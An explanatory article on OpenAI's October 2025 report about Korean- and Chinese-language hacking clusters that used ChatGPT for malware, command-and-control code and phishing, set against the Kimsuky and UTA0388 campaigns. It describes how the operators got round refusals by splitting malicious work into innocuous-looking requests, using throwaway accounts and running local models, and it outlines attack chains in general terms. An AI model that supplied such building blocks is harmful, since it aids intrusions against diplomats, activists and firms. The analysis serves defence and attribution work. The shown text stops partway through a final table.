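# OpenAI's October 2025 report on Korean- and Chinese-language hackers using ChatGPT

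## What OpenAI reported and how its threat reports work

On 7 October 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on people who had used its models for hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. Two of the cases concern hackers who worked through clusters of ChatGPT accounts. The operators of one cluster wrote mainly in Korean, and those of the other in Chinese. Both groups used ChatGPT to write and debug malware, which is software built to damage, spy on or take over a computer. They also used it for phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to make someone open a malicious file or link, or reveal a password. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed technical indicators to other companies.

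OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given either cluster capabilities beyond what known public techniques and resources would have allowed. It wrote that the Chinese-language operators mainly sought "incremental efficiency", meaning they wanted to do the same work faster, with fewer errors or in more languages. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the web announcement of the report, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

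The finding does not rule out that the model was useful to attackers. An attacker who once needed a translator for an email in Japanese can now use the model to translate it in a minute. This gain is not novel under OpenAI's definition, because translators already existed.

### The series

Security companies have long published threat reports that describe attackers they have observed so that others can recognize them. OpenAI's series began on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which covered five groups, two linked to China and one each linked to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's services to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and run basic coding tasks. OpenAI compared this with earlier tests in which outside security experts had found that GPT-4 offered only limited, incremental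 help beyond non-AI tools. Microsoft worked on the same investigation, and its companion post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), also reported no particularly novel attack technique.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May. When OpenAI published *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) in October, it counted more than 20 operations disrupted since the start of that year. Two more reports preceded the October 2025 one: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published on 21 February, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI: June 2025*, which covered ten cases. In October 2025, OpenAI put the total since February 2024 at over 40 networks, including those used for scams and propaganda as well as hacking. The most recent report in the series, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026),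 covers influence campaigns from Russia and Iran.

The October 2025 report has seven case-study chapters. Only the first three are about cyber operations.

| Chapter | Who held the accounts, according to OpenAI | What they used ChatGPT for |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware tooling development | An operator with apparent ties to Russian-speaking criminal groups | Building and debugging parts of malware |
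| Korean-language operators | Korean-language users whom OpenAI could not itself identify | Malware development, phishing drafts |
| Phish and Scripts | Chinese-language users whose activity overlapped with a known hacking group | Phishing emails, tool and malware development |
| Scam operations | Networks likely in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Translation, fake investment experts, messages to victims |
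| Authoritarian-linked abuses | Individuals with apparent links to Chinese government entities | Proposals for monitoring systems, research on critics |
| "Stop News" | A Russian influence operation returning after an earlier ban | Articles and video scripts, mostly on Africa and Ukraine |
| "Nine—emdash Line" | An influence operation from China | Social media posts on the Philippines, Vietnam, Hong Kong and the US |

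### How a case is laid out

Most chapters have four parts: actor, behavior, completions and impact. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had adapted this structure from the "ABC" (actor, behavior, content) scheme used by Graphika, a firm that analyzes online networks. OpenAI replaced content with completions, the term for what a language model produces in response to a request.

OpenAI explains under "actor" who it thinks held the accounts and why. Analysts often begin with a threat cluster, a group of activity that shares tools, infrastructure or targets, before they know who is behind it. Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an operation, may come later, with a stated level of confidence. "Behavior" covers how the operators worked, including their languages, their hours and how they divided tasks among accounts. "Completions" covers what they got from the model, but many of these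 entries in the cyber chapters describe what the operators asked for, and readers cannot always tell how much the model supplied.

"Impact" means different things in different chapters. For influence operations, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure from the Brookings Institution of how far a campaign has reached real audiences. The cyber chapters have no such measure and no count of victims. In them, OpenAI reports that it closed the accounts and shared indicators, and gives its judgement on whether the model enabled anything new. That judgement compares the model's help with what was already public and does not measure harm.

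OpenAI has since changed the layout of at least some reports. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has the middle headings "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity", which separate what the operators did on ChatGPT from everything else they did.

### From lure to backdoor

In a typical espionage intrusion, the attackers first choose a target and research where that person works, whom the person trusts and which software the organization runs. Next they prepare a lure, a message or document meant to persuade the target to act. Sending a lure to specific people is called spear phishing. The lure may lead to a fake login page that collects a password or carry a file that installs malware.

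In many intrusions the malware is a backdoor, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. A full-featured backdoor, called a remote-access trojan (RAT), may also take screenshots or copy files. Attackers send orders to infected machines and receive results through a channel called command and control (C2). They often encrypt this traffic or disguise it as ordinary web browsing so that the victim's security software doesn't flag it. Once the channel works, they can explore the machine, steal saved passwords and send documents out.

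OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes phishing emails that a suspected China-based group sent to some of the company's employees in May 2024. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Opening the attachment would have displayed a list of what looked like ChatGPT error messages while starting a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st in the background. The company's defenses blocked the emails. Its investigators then examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found ChatGPT accounts using it too. The people using those accounts had asked about software vulnerabilities and requested help with debugging code and finding themes that would interest government employees.

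A chatbot can therefore help an attacker summarize public information about a target, write or translate the lure, program the backdoor and the server that controls it, and write scripts for use after the break-in. Microsoft had listed much the same tasks in February 2024: reconnaissance, coding and language. The attacker still sends the email, runs the server and operates the backdoor outside the chatbot. OpenAI called this use of its model an "intermediate phase" because the operators already had internet access and email accounts when they came to the model, and had not yet released the finished malware or message. An AI company can therefore see drafts that never reach an email provider, but it usually can't tell whether anyone used them.

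### What the executive summary claims

OpenAI's October 2025 executive summary begins with the claim that hackers and scammers were adding AI to existing workflows rather than building new workflows around it. One example is a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its routine more efficient and free of errors.

OpenAI also saw more operators who appeared to use several AI models. The Russian "Stop News" operators had ChatGPT write descriptions of video scenes, apparently for another company's video generator. The Chinese-language hackers researched what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. When operators spread their work this way, each AI company has a record of only part of it. OpenAI acknowledged this when it credited its competitor Anthropic, whose published findings had let OpenAI connect an influence operation on Anthropic's models with one that OpenAI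 had disrupted the year before.

On hacking, OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" and that it had seen no new tactics. By its account, the operators got most of their results from requests that looked innocent, then likely used them maliciously outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its examples are translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. A programmer might ask the same question about how to encrypt messages between two computers whether they are building a business application or a C2 channel. Judging such requests by their wording alone would therefore miss attackers, while refusing them all would turn away many ordinary users.

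OpenAI says it therefore looks at patterns of behavior rather than isolated exchanges. In its cases, these patterns have included infrastructure shared with a phishing campaign, work on the same code over many conversations, and an account whose registration address had also reportedly sent phishing emails. Much of this evidence lies outside the text of any prompt. In a case from June 2025, the Russian-speaking developer of malware that OpenAI named ScopeCreep signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Many of those conversations would have looked like a programmer fixing a bug if read alone, but OpenAI connected the accounts and banned them.

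A refusal stops a request immediately, but a ban comes only after investigators have seen enough to recognize a pattern. By then, the operator already has whatever the model wrote. Attackers can therefore get useful code from the model even if it refused malicious requests from the same accounts.

### The Russian-speaking malware case

In the third cyber case, OpenAI banned several accounts that it believed a single Russian-speaking operator ran. It tied them to criminal groups because it saw evidence of the work posted in a Telegram channel for such groups. The operator was developing a remote-access trojan, tools for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency, and ways to hide them from security software. When direct requests for malicious content failed, the operator asked for building blocks and likely assembled them elsewhere. The model refused to write a keylogger (a program that records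 what a victim types) or direct exploits (code for attacking a known flaw). It did produce code for extracting saved browser passwords, getting around Windows security warnings and disguising programs from antivirus scanners. OpenAI says in this chapter that the model refused requests that were clearly malicious and also "lacked any legitimate application", which is a narrow standard. Some prompts called for deep knowledge of Windows, while others automated chores such as generating passwords in bulk or filling in job applications. The operator kept returning to the same code, which suggested steady development rather than casual testing. OpenAI could not verify what happened off its platform. It concluded that the model had given the operator nothing unavailable from public sources, in nearly the same sentence that it had used for SweetSpecter in 2024 and for two China-linked groups in June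 2025. It reached the same conclusion about the Chinese-language accounts, although those showed signs of state intelligence work and the motive here was apparently money.

### The LLM ATT&CK categories

Two of the three cyber chapters include a table that sorts the requests into "LLM ATT&CK" categories. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of real attackers' methods that defenders use as a common vocabulary. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains it. Microsoft first proposed the LLM categories in February 2024 as additions to ATT&CK or to ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks involving AI.

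Microsoft's appendix lists nine categories. Reconnaissance and vulnerability research involve gathering information. Four others involve building things: scripting, software development, crafting payloads (the parts of malware that carry out the attacker's aims) and resource development, a broader category that includes operational planning. Another is social engineering, or manipulating people, which includes phishing. The last two are avoiding detection and bypassing security features such as two-factor login.

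OpenAI has used the list loosely. Its October 2025 report uses the labels "post-compromise activity" and "infrastructure profiling", neither of which is among Microsoft's nine. In June 2025, OpenAI had applied "infrastructure profiling" to someone who used the model to pick out network addresses from pasted text. In October, it applied the same label to the Russian-speaking operator's work on building C2 infrastructure, while the Chinese-language chapter put C2 work under payload crafting. The labels give a quick idea of what kind of help an operator wanted, but counting them across cases to measure a trend would partly measure OpenAI's classification habits. The Korean-language chapter has no such table, only a list of the areas in which its operators sought help.

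## The Korean-language accounts

*Cyber Operation* (2025), a three-page chapter of OpenAI's October report, describes how the operators of the Korean-language accounts used ChatGPT.

### What the operators worked on

Many of the accounts were active in narrow windows of time, and each seems to have kept to a single kind of task, such as converting Chrome extensions into Safari extensions for Apple's App Store, setting up private network connections on Windows servers, or writing extensions for Finder, the macOS file manager. This pattern might come from a team dividing up its work, or from one person separating projects so that no single account reveals all of them. OpenAI does not choose between these explanations.

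Some of the malware work involved running a program in a computer's memory without saving it to disk, where a virus scanner would be more likely to find it. The operators also explored how to intercept other programs' calls to Windows, which can let malware watch or change what those programs do. They generated and debugged scripts that steal saved passwords and cookies from Chrome and Edge, along with the keys that protect them. A stolen cookie can let an attacker into an account without a password.

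The operators also used ChatGPT to work on copies of reCAPTCHA, Google's test that visitors are human, to make fake login pages more convincing. They drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, imitating messages from government bodies or financial companies. They also asked for help with code that interacts with cryptocurrency wallets.

They also experimented with cloud storage services and GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. On GitHub, they were interested in fetching files and handling access tokens, which let a program log in without a person typing a password. One account holder had the model write a sample privacy policy for the App Store. OpenAI placed many of these requests in the gray zone. It doesn't explain what the Apple extensions were for.

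### The embassy campaign

OpenAI linked the accounts to a campaign that the security company Trellix had described two months earlier in *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt* (2025). Trellix believes that hackers linked to North Korea sent at least 19 spear-phishing emails to embassies and foreign ministries, mostly European missions in Seoul, between March and July 2025. The Record's *North Korea-linked hackers target embassies in Seoul in new espionage campaign* gave the figure as 19 embassies and ministries, but Trellix was counting emails.

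The earliest known email, from 6 March, looked like a notice about a gas safety inspection, and Trellix thinks it was probably a test. Later emails claimed to come from people diplomats would expect to hear from, including an EU official offering the minutes of a meeting, a protocol officer at the US Embassy with an invitation to an Independence Day party, and a magazine editor asking ambassadors for interviews. The attackers timed many of the emails to fit real diplomatic events and sent several early in the morning so that they would be waiting when the embassy opened.

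Each email led to a password-protected archive and supplied the password, as if the protection were for confidentiality. Antivirus software has trouble inspecting such archives. The archive contained a Windows shortcut with the name and icon of a PDF. Opening it started a hidden script that downloaded more files from GitHub and scheduled itself to run again. Trellix collected 54 decoy documents in languages including Korean, Persian, Arabic and French. They contained no malicious code and were only meant to make the lure look authentic.

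The script listed the computer's system details and running programs, then uploaded the list to a private GitHub repository, a project folder that the attackers controlled. It also read a text file there that contained the current Dropbox address of the final malware. The attackers could switch every infected machine to a new version by editing that file. Many organizations let their staff use GitHub, so the traffic didn't stand out.

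The final malware was a variant of XenoRAT, a remote-access trojan that can record keystrokes and turn on the webcam and microphone. XenoRAT is open source, as The Record notes, so the attackers could download and change it without having to write a trojan or ask a chatbot for one.

### How well the two accounts fit

| | Accounts that OpenAI banned | Campaign that Trellix described |
|---|---|---|
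| Language | Operators wrote to the model mainly in Korean | Decoys in Korean, English and at least four other languages; Korean email services |
| Time zones | UTC+8 and UTC+9, with no shares given | 62% of activity in UTC+8, 35.5% in UTC+9 |
| GitHub | Fetching files, handling access tokens | Malware that logs in with a token, fetches files and uploads data |
| Cloud storage | pCloud, file.io, Google Drive | Dropbox, Google Drive, the Korean service Daum |
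| Running malware in memory | Explored as a technique | Used to load XenoRAT |
| Lures | Cryptocurrency, government, finance | Diplomatic invitations, letters and minutes |
| Systems | Windows and macOS | Windows |

The most specific match between the ChatGPT accounts and the embassy campaign is GitHub. Malware like the campaign's has to log in to GitHub with a token and fetch files. The operators asked ChatGPT about both, but ordinary programmers also do these things routinely. Trellix also noted that the Korean security company Enki had reported the same method in June 2025, with different GitHub accounts. The ChatGPT users could therefore have belonged to a related operation or copied an already public technique.

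OpenAI wrote that indicators from its own investigation overlapped with Trellix's findings. It specifies the language, the hours of activity, and "operational themes and topics", which would fit many hackers. The chapter includes no evidence as specific as the registration address that tied one of the Chinese-language accounts to phishing, though OpenAI may have stronger evidence that it did not publish.

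The phishing emails drafted on ChatGPT don't resemble the ones that reached the embassies. The drafts posed as messages from a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, which suits theft, while the embassy emails posed as diplomatic correspondence, which suits espionage. One group may do both, but the lures are the weakest match between the two sets of activity.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious binaries (compiled programs, such as the XenoRAT variant) in the campaign Trellix described. That finding doesn't cover the emails, decoy documents, and scripts connecting the shortcut to GitHub and Dropbox, which made up much of the campaign. OpenAI thought it possible that the same operators were using its models while they placed malware on developer and cloud platforms.

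### Who the operators were

Trellix attributes the embassy campaign to Kimsuky, a hacking group also known as APT43. The Record reports that the group has been active since at least 2012 and targets governments, think tanks, academics and media organizations. The United States and its Pacific allies imposed sanctions on it in 2023. The security company Genians says it operates under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency.

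The targets and the Korean email services were consistent with Kimsuky, but other groups could have chosen them too. The infrastructure is better evidence of Kimsuky's involvement. Trellix traced emails and log entries to a server known from an earlier Kimsuky campaign that used XenoRAT. It also recognized a fake journalist's address that had appeared repeatedly in North Korean phishing against Americans in 2024.

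The attackers' working hours pointed to China instead. They worked Monday to Friday, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and 62% of their activity fell in UTC+8, China's time zone. Only 35.5% fell in UTC+9, the zone of both Koreas. They also stopped for Chinese holidays, taking three days off for the Qingming festival in early April and several for Labor Day in May. Trellix found no such clear breaks on Korean holidays.

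This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The Qingming break ran from Friday 4 April to Sunday 6 April 2025, so people who take weekends off would have missed only one working day. The May break ran from Thursday 1 May to Monday 5 May, which included a weekend, and 1 May is also a holiday in North Korea. Across both breaks, a Chinese calendar therefore explains the silence better than a North Korean one on at most three working days. The working hours are also hard to tell apart, since eight to six in Beijing is nine to seven in Pyongyang.

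Trellix offered three explanations: North Koreans were working from China, Chinese hackers were imitating Kimsuky, or hackers from the two countries were working together. The first would not be new, since North Korean hackers often work from China and Russia. Trellix still named North Korea as the sponsor, and had medium confidence that the operators were working from China or were "culturally Chinese".

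A similar problem arose the same summer, when two hackers published the contents of a workstation in the magazine *Phrack* and claimed that its user, whom they called "Kim", belonged to Kimsuky. Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* objected that "Kim's" office hours proved little, because China is only one hour behind Korea and North Korean hackers are stationed there. AhnLab's *Larva-25010* concluded that the user worked with Kimsuky but had Chinese as a main language and spoke no Korean. S2W, another Korean security company, thought the user was unlikely to be directly associated with Kimsuky. According to The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government, But Was It Really North Korea* (2025), the browser history showed that the user used Google Translate to translate Korean text into Chinese.

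The ChatGPT accounts differ from "Kim" in this respect. Someone who couldn't read Korean would have little reason to give a chatbot instructions in it, so the use of Korean is evidence against the idea that Chinese hackers who didn't know the language ran these accounts. It doesn't show whether the users were North Koreans, South Koreans, or some of the many Korean speakers who live in China.

OpenAI said the overlap was consistent with what the security community knows about North Korean hackers, but that it could not independently attribute the accounts. It also said it blocks access from North Korea. Anyone there would have to connect through another country, so an account's apparent location would be weak evidence of who owns it. OpenAI had been similarly careful in June 2025 about accounts whose behavior it likened to North Korean schemes to get remote IT jobs under false identities,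 writing that it "cannot determine the locations or nationalities" of the people involved.

"Korean-language" is the exact description because it refers only to what OpenAI observed. "North Korean" adds a conclusion about who employed the operators, and "Korean" adds one about their nationality. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) uses "Korean-language", but TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance*, does not.

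### The impact finding and its gaps

For this cluster too, OpenAI found no evidence that access to the model had "enabled novel capabilities beyond what is already publicly available".

The chapter refers to "many accounts" working in narrow time windows but doesn't give the number of accounts, the months in which they were active or the date of the bans. It also doesn't include whether the scripts for stealing passwords worked or whether anyone sent the phishing drafts.

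OpenAI listed kinds of requests that the model had refused in the Russian-speaking case, but the Korean-language chapter mentions no refusals. Only the general statement about refusals in the executive summary covers the Korean-language accounts. The chapter also gives no estimate of the operators' skill or of the time they saved, although OpenAI commented on both for the Chinese-language accounts.

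### Later traces

None of the eight case studies in OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers these accounts. Security companies have kept following the hackers who use GitHub for C2. In April 2026, Fortinet described new attacks on South Korean organizations that again began with a disguised shortcut and sent data to GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026). Earlier versions of these attacks had spread XenoRAT.

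Genians published the most informative report in August 2026, after months of work on a Kimsuky operation that also used GitHub. By then the attackers were using a different open-source trojan, AsyncRAT. They named files of stolen system information and disguised their malware as a text document in exactly the same way as in the embassy campaign. These matches are stronger evidence of a link than the use of GitHub, because an outsider would have little reason to copy such small details.

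Genians had obtained logs, including keystrokes, from the group's C2 infrastructure, where the attackers also developed and tested malware. One operator typed a question in Korean about switching off a reporting function in Microsoft's antivirus program, translated it into English with Google Translate, and pasted the result into ChatGPT. Other Korean text in the logs had North Korean spellings, which the writer kept when correcting the text. The operators also used a Chinese-language edition of an office program. That combination fits the first of Trellix's three explanations, North Koreans working in China, though different users can share the same tools.

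The logs strengthen the case that people with the embassy campaign's tools used ChatGPT, but they don't show that those people ran the accounts banned in 2025. The operator in the logs wrote to ChatGPT in English, while the banned accounts mostly wrote in Korean. If the group now routinely translates its prompts into English, OpenAI's investigators would no longer see the Korean that gave this cluster its name.

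The difference in lures has also narrowed. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* (2026) examined 13 malicious shortcuts from 11 to 19 August and attributed them to the same group. Their themes had spread from diplomacy, security and academia to insurance premiums, interest payments and other business matters, closer to the financial emails that OpenAI had seen. Four of the 11 distinct decoy documents had the name of an AI coding tool in their file data and the same creation time to the second. The attackers had sent some with placeholder text where a real figure should have been.

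The group has also looked for ways to do without companies like OpenAI. Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) led with another of the August findings, that Kimsuky had set up three programs for running language models on its own machines. Genians saw signs that the operators had connected one of the programs to a collection of documents so that the model could answer questions about them, but no sign that the operators had trained a model themselves. When a model runs locally, no outside provider receives the conversations or has an account to ban.

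## The Chinese-language accounts and the group UTA0388

Outside researchers had already described the hackers whom OpenAI connects with the Chinese-language accounts. In July 2025, *Phish and Chips*, by the American email security company Proofpoint, covered three China-aligned groups that had spent the spring trying to break into Taiwan's semiconductor industry and related businesses. Proofpoint named one of them UNK_DropPitch, using the prefix "UNK" for threat clusters it has not watched long enough to give a permanent number.

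### The invented investment firm

In April and May 2025, UNK_DropPitch emailed people at several large investment banks who analyze Taiwan's chip and technology companies. The group posed as a fictitious investment firm that wanted to collaborate with them. Proofpoint took the choice of targets as a sign that Chinese intelligence collection reached beyond the companies that design and make chips.

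One email from late April had a link that appeared to lead to a PDF but downloaded an archive. The archive contained a harmless program and a malicious library, a file of code that the program loads when it starts. This trick, called DLL side-loading, lets malware run inside software that looks legitimate. The library contained a simple backdoor called HealthKick.

HealthKick disguised its traffic as TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web browsing. It could read a command only if the imitation TLS label appeared twice, and Proofpoint could not tell whether the developers had intended this. HealthKick scrambled the messages inside this fake TLS traffic with a fixed key that looked like a placeholder from a programming tutorial.

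In late May the group sent an even cruder program, which connected to the attackers' server and waited for commands. It handled errors so poorly that it treated the server's greeting as a command. The program and the server also sent each other regular signals to keep the connection alive, and these often got mixed up with the operators' typing, causing more errors. Proofpoint also saw typing mistakes, so a person was probably entering the commands by hand. If a victim looked interesting, the operators installed a legitimate Intel program for managing computers remotely.

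Some of the group's servers had names that referred to the hacker in the television series *Mr. Robot*. Proofpoint searched for similar names and found more servers, several of which the group had used in June against American universities and think tanks. One server had a security certificate that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used with other malware. Proofpoint could not tell whether the groups shared that malware or only a way of obtaining servers. It reported no use of AI.

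### Fabricated researchers

Volexity, another American security company, calls the group UTA0388. It published its findings on 8 October 2025, the day after OpenAI's report. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists the post as *APT Meets GPT*, by Callum Roxan, Killian Raimbaud and Steven Adair. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable and patient hacking group that usually works for a state.)

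Volexity first detected the campaigns between June and August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. The targets were in North America, Asia and Europe. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in the early emails, the group posed as senior researchers and analysts at real-sounding organizations that did not exist. The group later used other identities and wrote in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

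At first the attackers put the link in the opening email. Later they often started a conversation and sent the link only after building some trust, a method known as rapport-building phishing. *Attacking Asia with AI*, a summary of the case by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, points out that waiting also lets attackers keep their servers hidden for longer. The links led to archives on the group's own servers or on ordinary cloud services such as OneDrive, and the archives used the same side-loading trick that Proofpoint had seen.

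The malware in these archives was GOVERSHELL, a backdoor written in Go. Volexity counted five variants between April and September 2025. Sources differ on how HealthKick relates to GOVERSHELL. The Hacker News calls it GOVERSHELL's predecessor, written in C++ rather than Go, but also lists it as the first of the five variants. OpenAI treats the two names as different companies' labels for the same malware. The difference affects comparisons between the backdoor and the ChatGPT requests, because the matching code that OpenAI saw was in Go.

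### What the operators asked ChatGPT for

The phishing drafts followed a formula that OpenAI describes as a short, formally polite email from a supposed academic, company employee or conference organizer to recipients such as university admissions staff, industry associations and vendors. The operators then asked ChatGPT for small changes, to adjust the tone, use a particular region's vocabulary or add references to specific institutions.

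The operators wanted text in English, Japanese and Chinese, with the Chinese in both simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan. Regional wording matters because a Taiwanese reader might notice mainland vocabulary in an email supposedly sent from Taipei. The operators polished the language of the emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures, which a suspicious recipient could easily check.

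Most of the coding requests that OpenAI lists concern command and control (C2). The operators wanted a program for the victim's computer and a server to control it, with encrypted messages, reports on the infected system and a way to run commands remotely. They asked for help moving the traffic to encrypted web connections, making it blend in with traffic from a commercial content-delivery network, and handling large messages without crashes. They also asked how to detect antivirus software and how to list running programs or stop them.

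Other requests were more routine. The operators asked for help installing nuclei and fscan, free tools that scan networks for weaknesses, and saving the results. They also asked for simple ways to make their code less recognizable, such as renaming parts of it.

OpenAI judged the operators' development work "technically competent but unsophisticated", with encryption as its main example. The operators discussed several fine points of AES, a standard encryption method, and asked about changing keys during a session, but they still used one fixed key. Anyone who extracts a fixed key from a copy of the malware may be able to read the messages it protects. HealthKick also used a fixed key, which is consistent with the same people having written both, but this shortcut is too common to identify anyone.

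### Comparing the requests with the backdoor

GOVERSHELL changed mostly in how it communicated with its server, and many of the ChatGPT requests were about the same thing. The table gives the dates from The Hacker News, CyCraft's description of each variant, and the most similar help that OpenAI reported.

| Variant | First seen | How it communicated | Most similar ChatGPT requests |
|---|---|---|---|
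| HealthKick | April 2025 | Imitation TLS with simple scrambling | No close match |
| TE32 | June 2025 | Imitation TLS with AES encryption | Go programs with AES-encrypted messages |
| TE64 | Early July 2025 | Encrypted web requests with regular status reports | Regular check-ins over the web, reports on the infected system |
| WebSocket | Mid-July 2025 | AES-encrypted WebSocket connection with a queue of tasks | Control over a WebSocket, then a move to its encrypted form |
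| Beacon | September 2025 | Encrypted web requests at randomized intervals | Code to test regular check-ins over encrypted connections |

The WebSocket variant is the closest match. A WebSocket keeps a connection open so that both sides can send messages at any time, and the operators asked for help with a control channel of this kind. But chat programs and live dashboards also use WebSockets, and much other malware contacts its server over encrypted web connections. A similar general design is therefore weak evidence that the code is the same.

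OpenAI also wrote that "implementation details" in some of the operators' Go code overlapped with published descriptions of the malware, which suggested that the operators had used models to try to support their main malware development. OpenAI did not specify which details matched, but an unusual message format or odd names would be much better evidence than a shared design.

OpenAI does not date the requests or the bans, so the order of events is also unknown. If the operators asked about WebSockets before mid-July, ChatGPT may have helped them write the WebSocket variant. If they asked later, they may have been repairing a backdoor that already worked or building one that Volexity never saw. It is also unclear whether the group still had the accounts when the Beacon variant appeared in September.

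CyCraft argues that the group's switch from C++ to Go, and its habit of rewriting the backdoor instead of improving the existing version, are typical of AI-generated code. But human developers also change languages and start again, especially when their first program is as faulty as the ones Proofpoint examined. The code's history is consistent with the use of ChatGPT, but would not be enough to show it without OpenAI's records.

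### DeepSeek and the signs of automation

OpenAI thought the operators were exploring mass phishing when they researched DeepSeek. In one possible design, a program would read web pages, compile a list of email addresses, and write each person a message likely to interest them. OpenAI could not confirm whether the operators built such a system or, if they did, which model it used.

Some of the emails that Volexity collected look like the output of a system of this kind working badly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one message could combine English, Mandarin and German, and that the group sent up to 26 emails within three days. Some of the malware archives also contained pornographic videos, meaningless text and Buddhist chants, which had no obvious use in an espionage campaign. According to CyCraft, the addresses the attackers had gathered included former employees' accounts and example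 addresses from templates. A person choosing targets one at a time would probably have left out the example addresses.

From the emails and files, Volexity concluded with medium confidence that UTA0388 had used automation, "LLM or otherwise", that in some cases generated and sent content with little or no human oversight. The words "or otherwise" matter because a simple script can collect addresses from websites, fill in a template and put the wrong language in an email without any language model. Volexity acknowledged that no single sign proved the use of an LLM, but thought the evidence as a whole strongly supported it.

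OpenAI's records, by contrast, show someone adjusting the tone and vocabulary of individual emails. Both accounts could be accurate. The group may have written some messages carefully and sent others automatically, or polished a template with ChatGPT and had a program fill it in for many recipients. The typing mistakes Proofpoint saw don't count against either possibility, because the operators made them after the phishing had worked, while controlling infected computers.

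Volexity did not have enough data to say whether the LLM-powered campaigns had succeeded. It expected the number of emails alone to give the group many chances to break in, even if some were in the wrong language.

### How the accounts support one another

Proofpoint provides the most independent evidence about the group. It described the group's targets and first backdoor about three months before OpenAI's report, without mentioning ChatGPT. OpenAI later saw the same interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry and in American universities and think tanks, but it knew of Proofpoint's findings when it wrote its report.

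OpenAI and Volexity seem to have been in contact before either published. OpenAI's report came out a day before Volexity's post but already used the name GOVERSHELL and linked to the post under a different title, *APT Gone Wild*, and an earlier date, 6 October. Companies often share findings this way, which can improve an investigation. But it means that Volexity's suspicion of LLM use and OpenAI's record of it may not be independent discoveries.

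The strongest published link between the accounts and the phishing is the email address used to register one of the accounts. OpenAI says this address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A shared address is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared language or interest in Taiwan. However, "reportedly" indicates that OpenAI was relying on someone else for the claim that the address sent phishing messages. OpenAI did not publish the address, so outsiders cannot compare it with the ones that Proofpoint listed. Only one account is known to have used the address, and OpenAI gives less detail about how it connected the others.

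Only OpenAI had the group's conversations with ChatGPT, so everyone else who names ChatGPT depends on its account. Later accounts can make the evidence look broader than it is. CyCraft writes that evidence "confirms" the group's use of ChatGPT, but it cites the same strange messages and files that Volexity had found, which cannot show which company's model the group used. The Hacker News credits OpenAI with the finding about ChatGPT.

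Volexity saw phishing emails in the three languages that OpenAI names, but also in French and German. OpenAI introduces its list with "including", so the list may be incomplete. The group could also have written the French and German emails with another model, a translation program or ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI did not find.

### Emails to Uyghur and Tibetan groups

OpenAI also wrote that the operators had targeted organizations associated with the "five poisons", the Chinese government's term for Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners, supporters of Taiwanese independence, and democracy activists. Proofpoint had not reported any such targets for UNK_DropPitch. In April 2026, *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) supported OpenAI's claim. The investigation was conducted by the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research unit that studies digital attacks on activists and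 journalists.

Around July 2025, the World Uyghur Congress received an email from a supposed researcher at a human rights institute. The investigators found no evidence that either existed. What looked like an attached report was a link to HealthKick. A Tibetan activist received an almost identical email that gave the sender a different location and organization. This second email contained three different personal names, which Brown and colleagues saw as a possible AI hallucination (a detail made up by a language model). Someone carelessly reusing an old template could have made the same mistake.

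Both emails came from an address that Volexity had also seen and that closely resembled one in Proofpoint's list. This ties the emails to UTA0388 more firmly than the malware alone would. But they predate OpenAI's report, so they don't show what the group did after it lost the accounts.

*Tall Tales* is not fully consistent about who sent them. It mainly covers a group it calls GLITTER CARP, which steals passwords with fake login pages. It describes UNK_DropPitch as a separate group, but one passage equates GLITTER CARP with the hackers Volexity had observed. The case for two groups is stronger because their methods differ and Proofpoint had tracked them under separate names.

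The two groups nevertheless attacked some of the same organizations and, in one case, the same person. Brown and colleagues think there was most likely some coordination, but could not tell whether the groups worked together directly or received their targets from a common source. They had medium confidence that private companies hired by the Chinese state may have been behind GLITTER CARP. They made no such judgement about UTA0388, but a contractor would also fit OpenAI's description of the account holders. OpenAI wrote that their activity looked like work done to meet Chinese intelligence requirements, but did not say who employed them.

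## How far the evidence supports the finding of incremental gains

OpenAI reached similar conclusions about the two clusters, but it had different evidence for each and worded the findings differently.

| | Korean-language accounts | Chinese-language accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Malware and C2 development, password-stealing scripts, phishing drafts in Korean | Phishing emails in at least three languages, C2 code, help with scanning tools |
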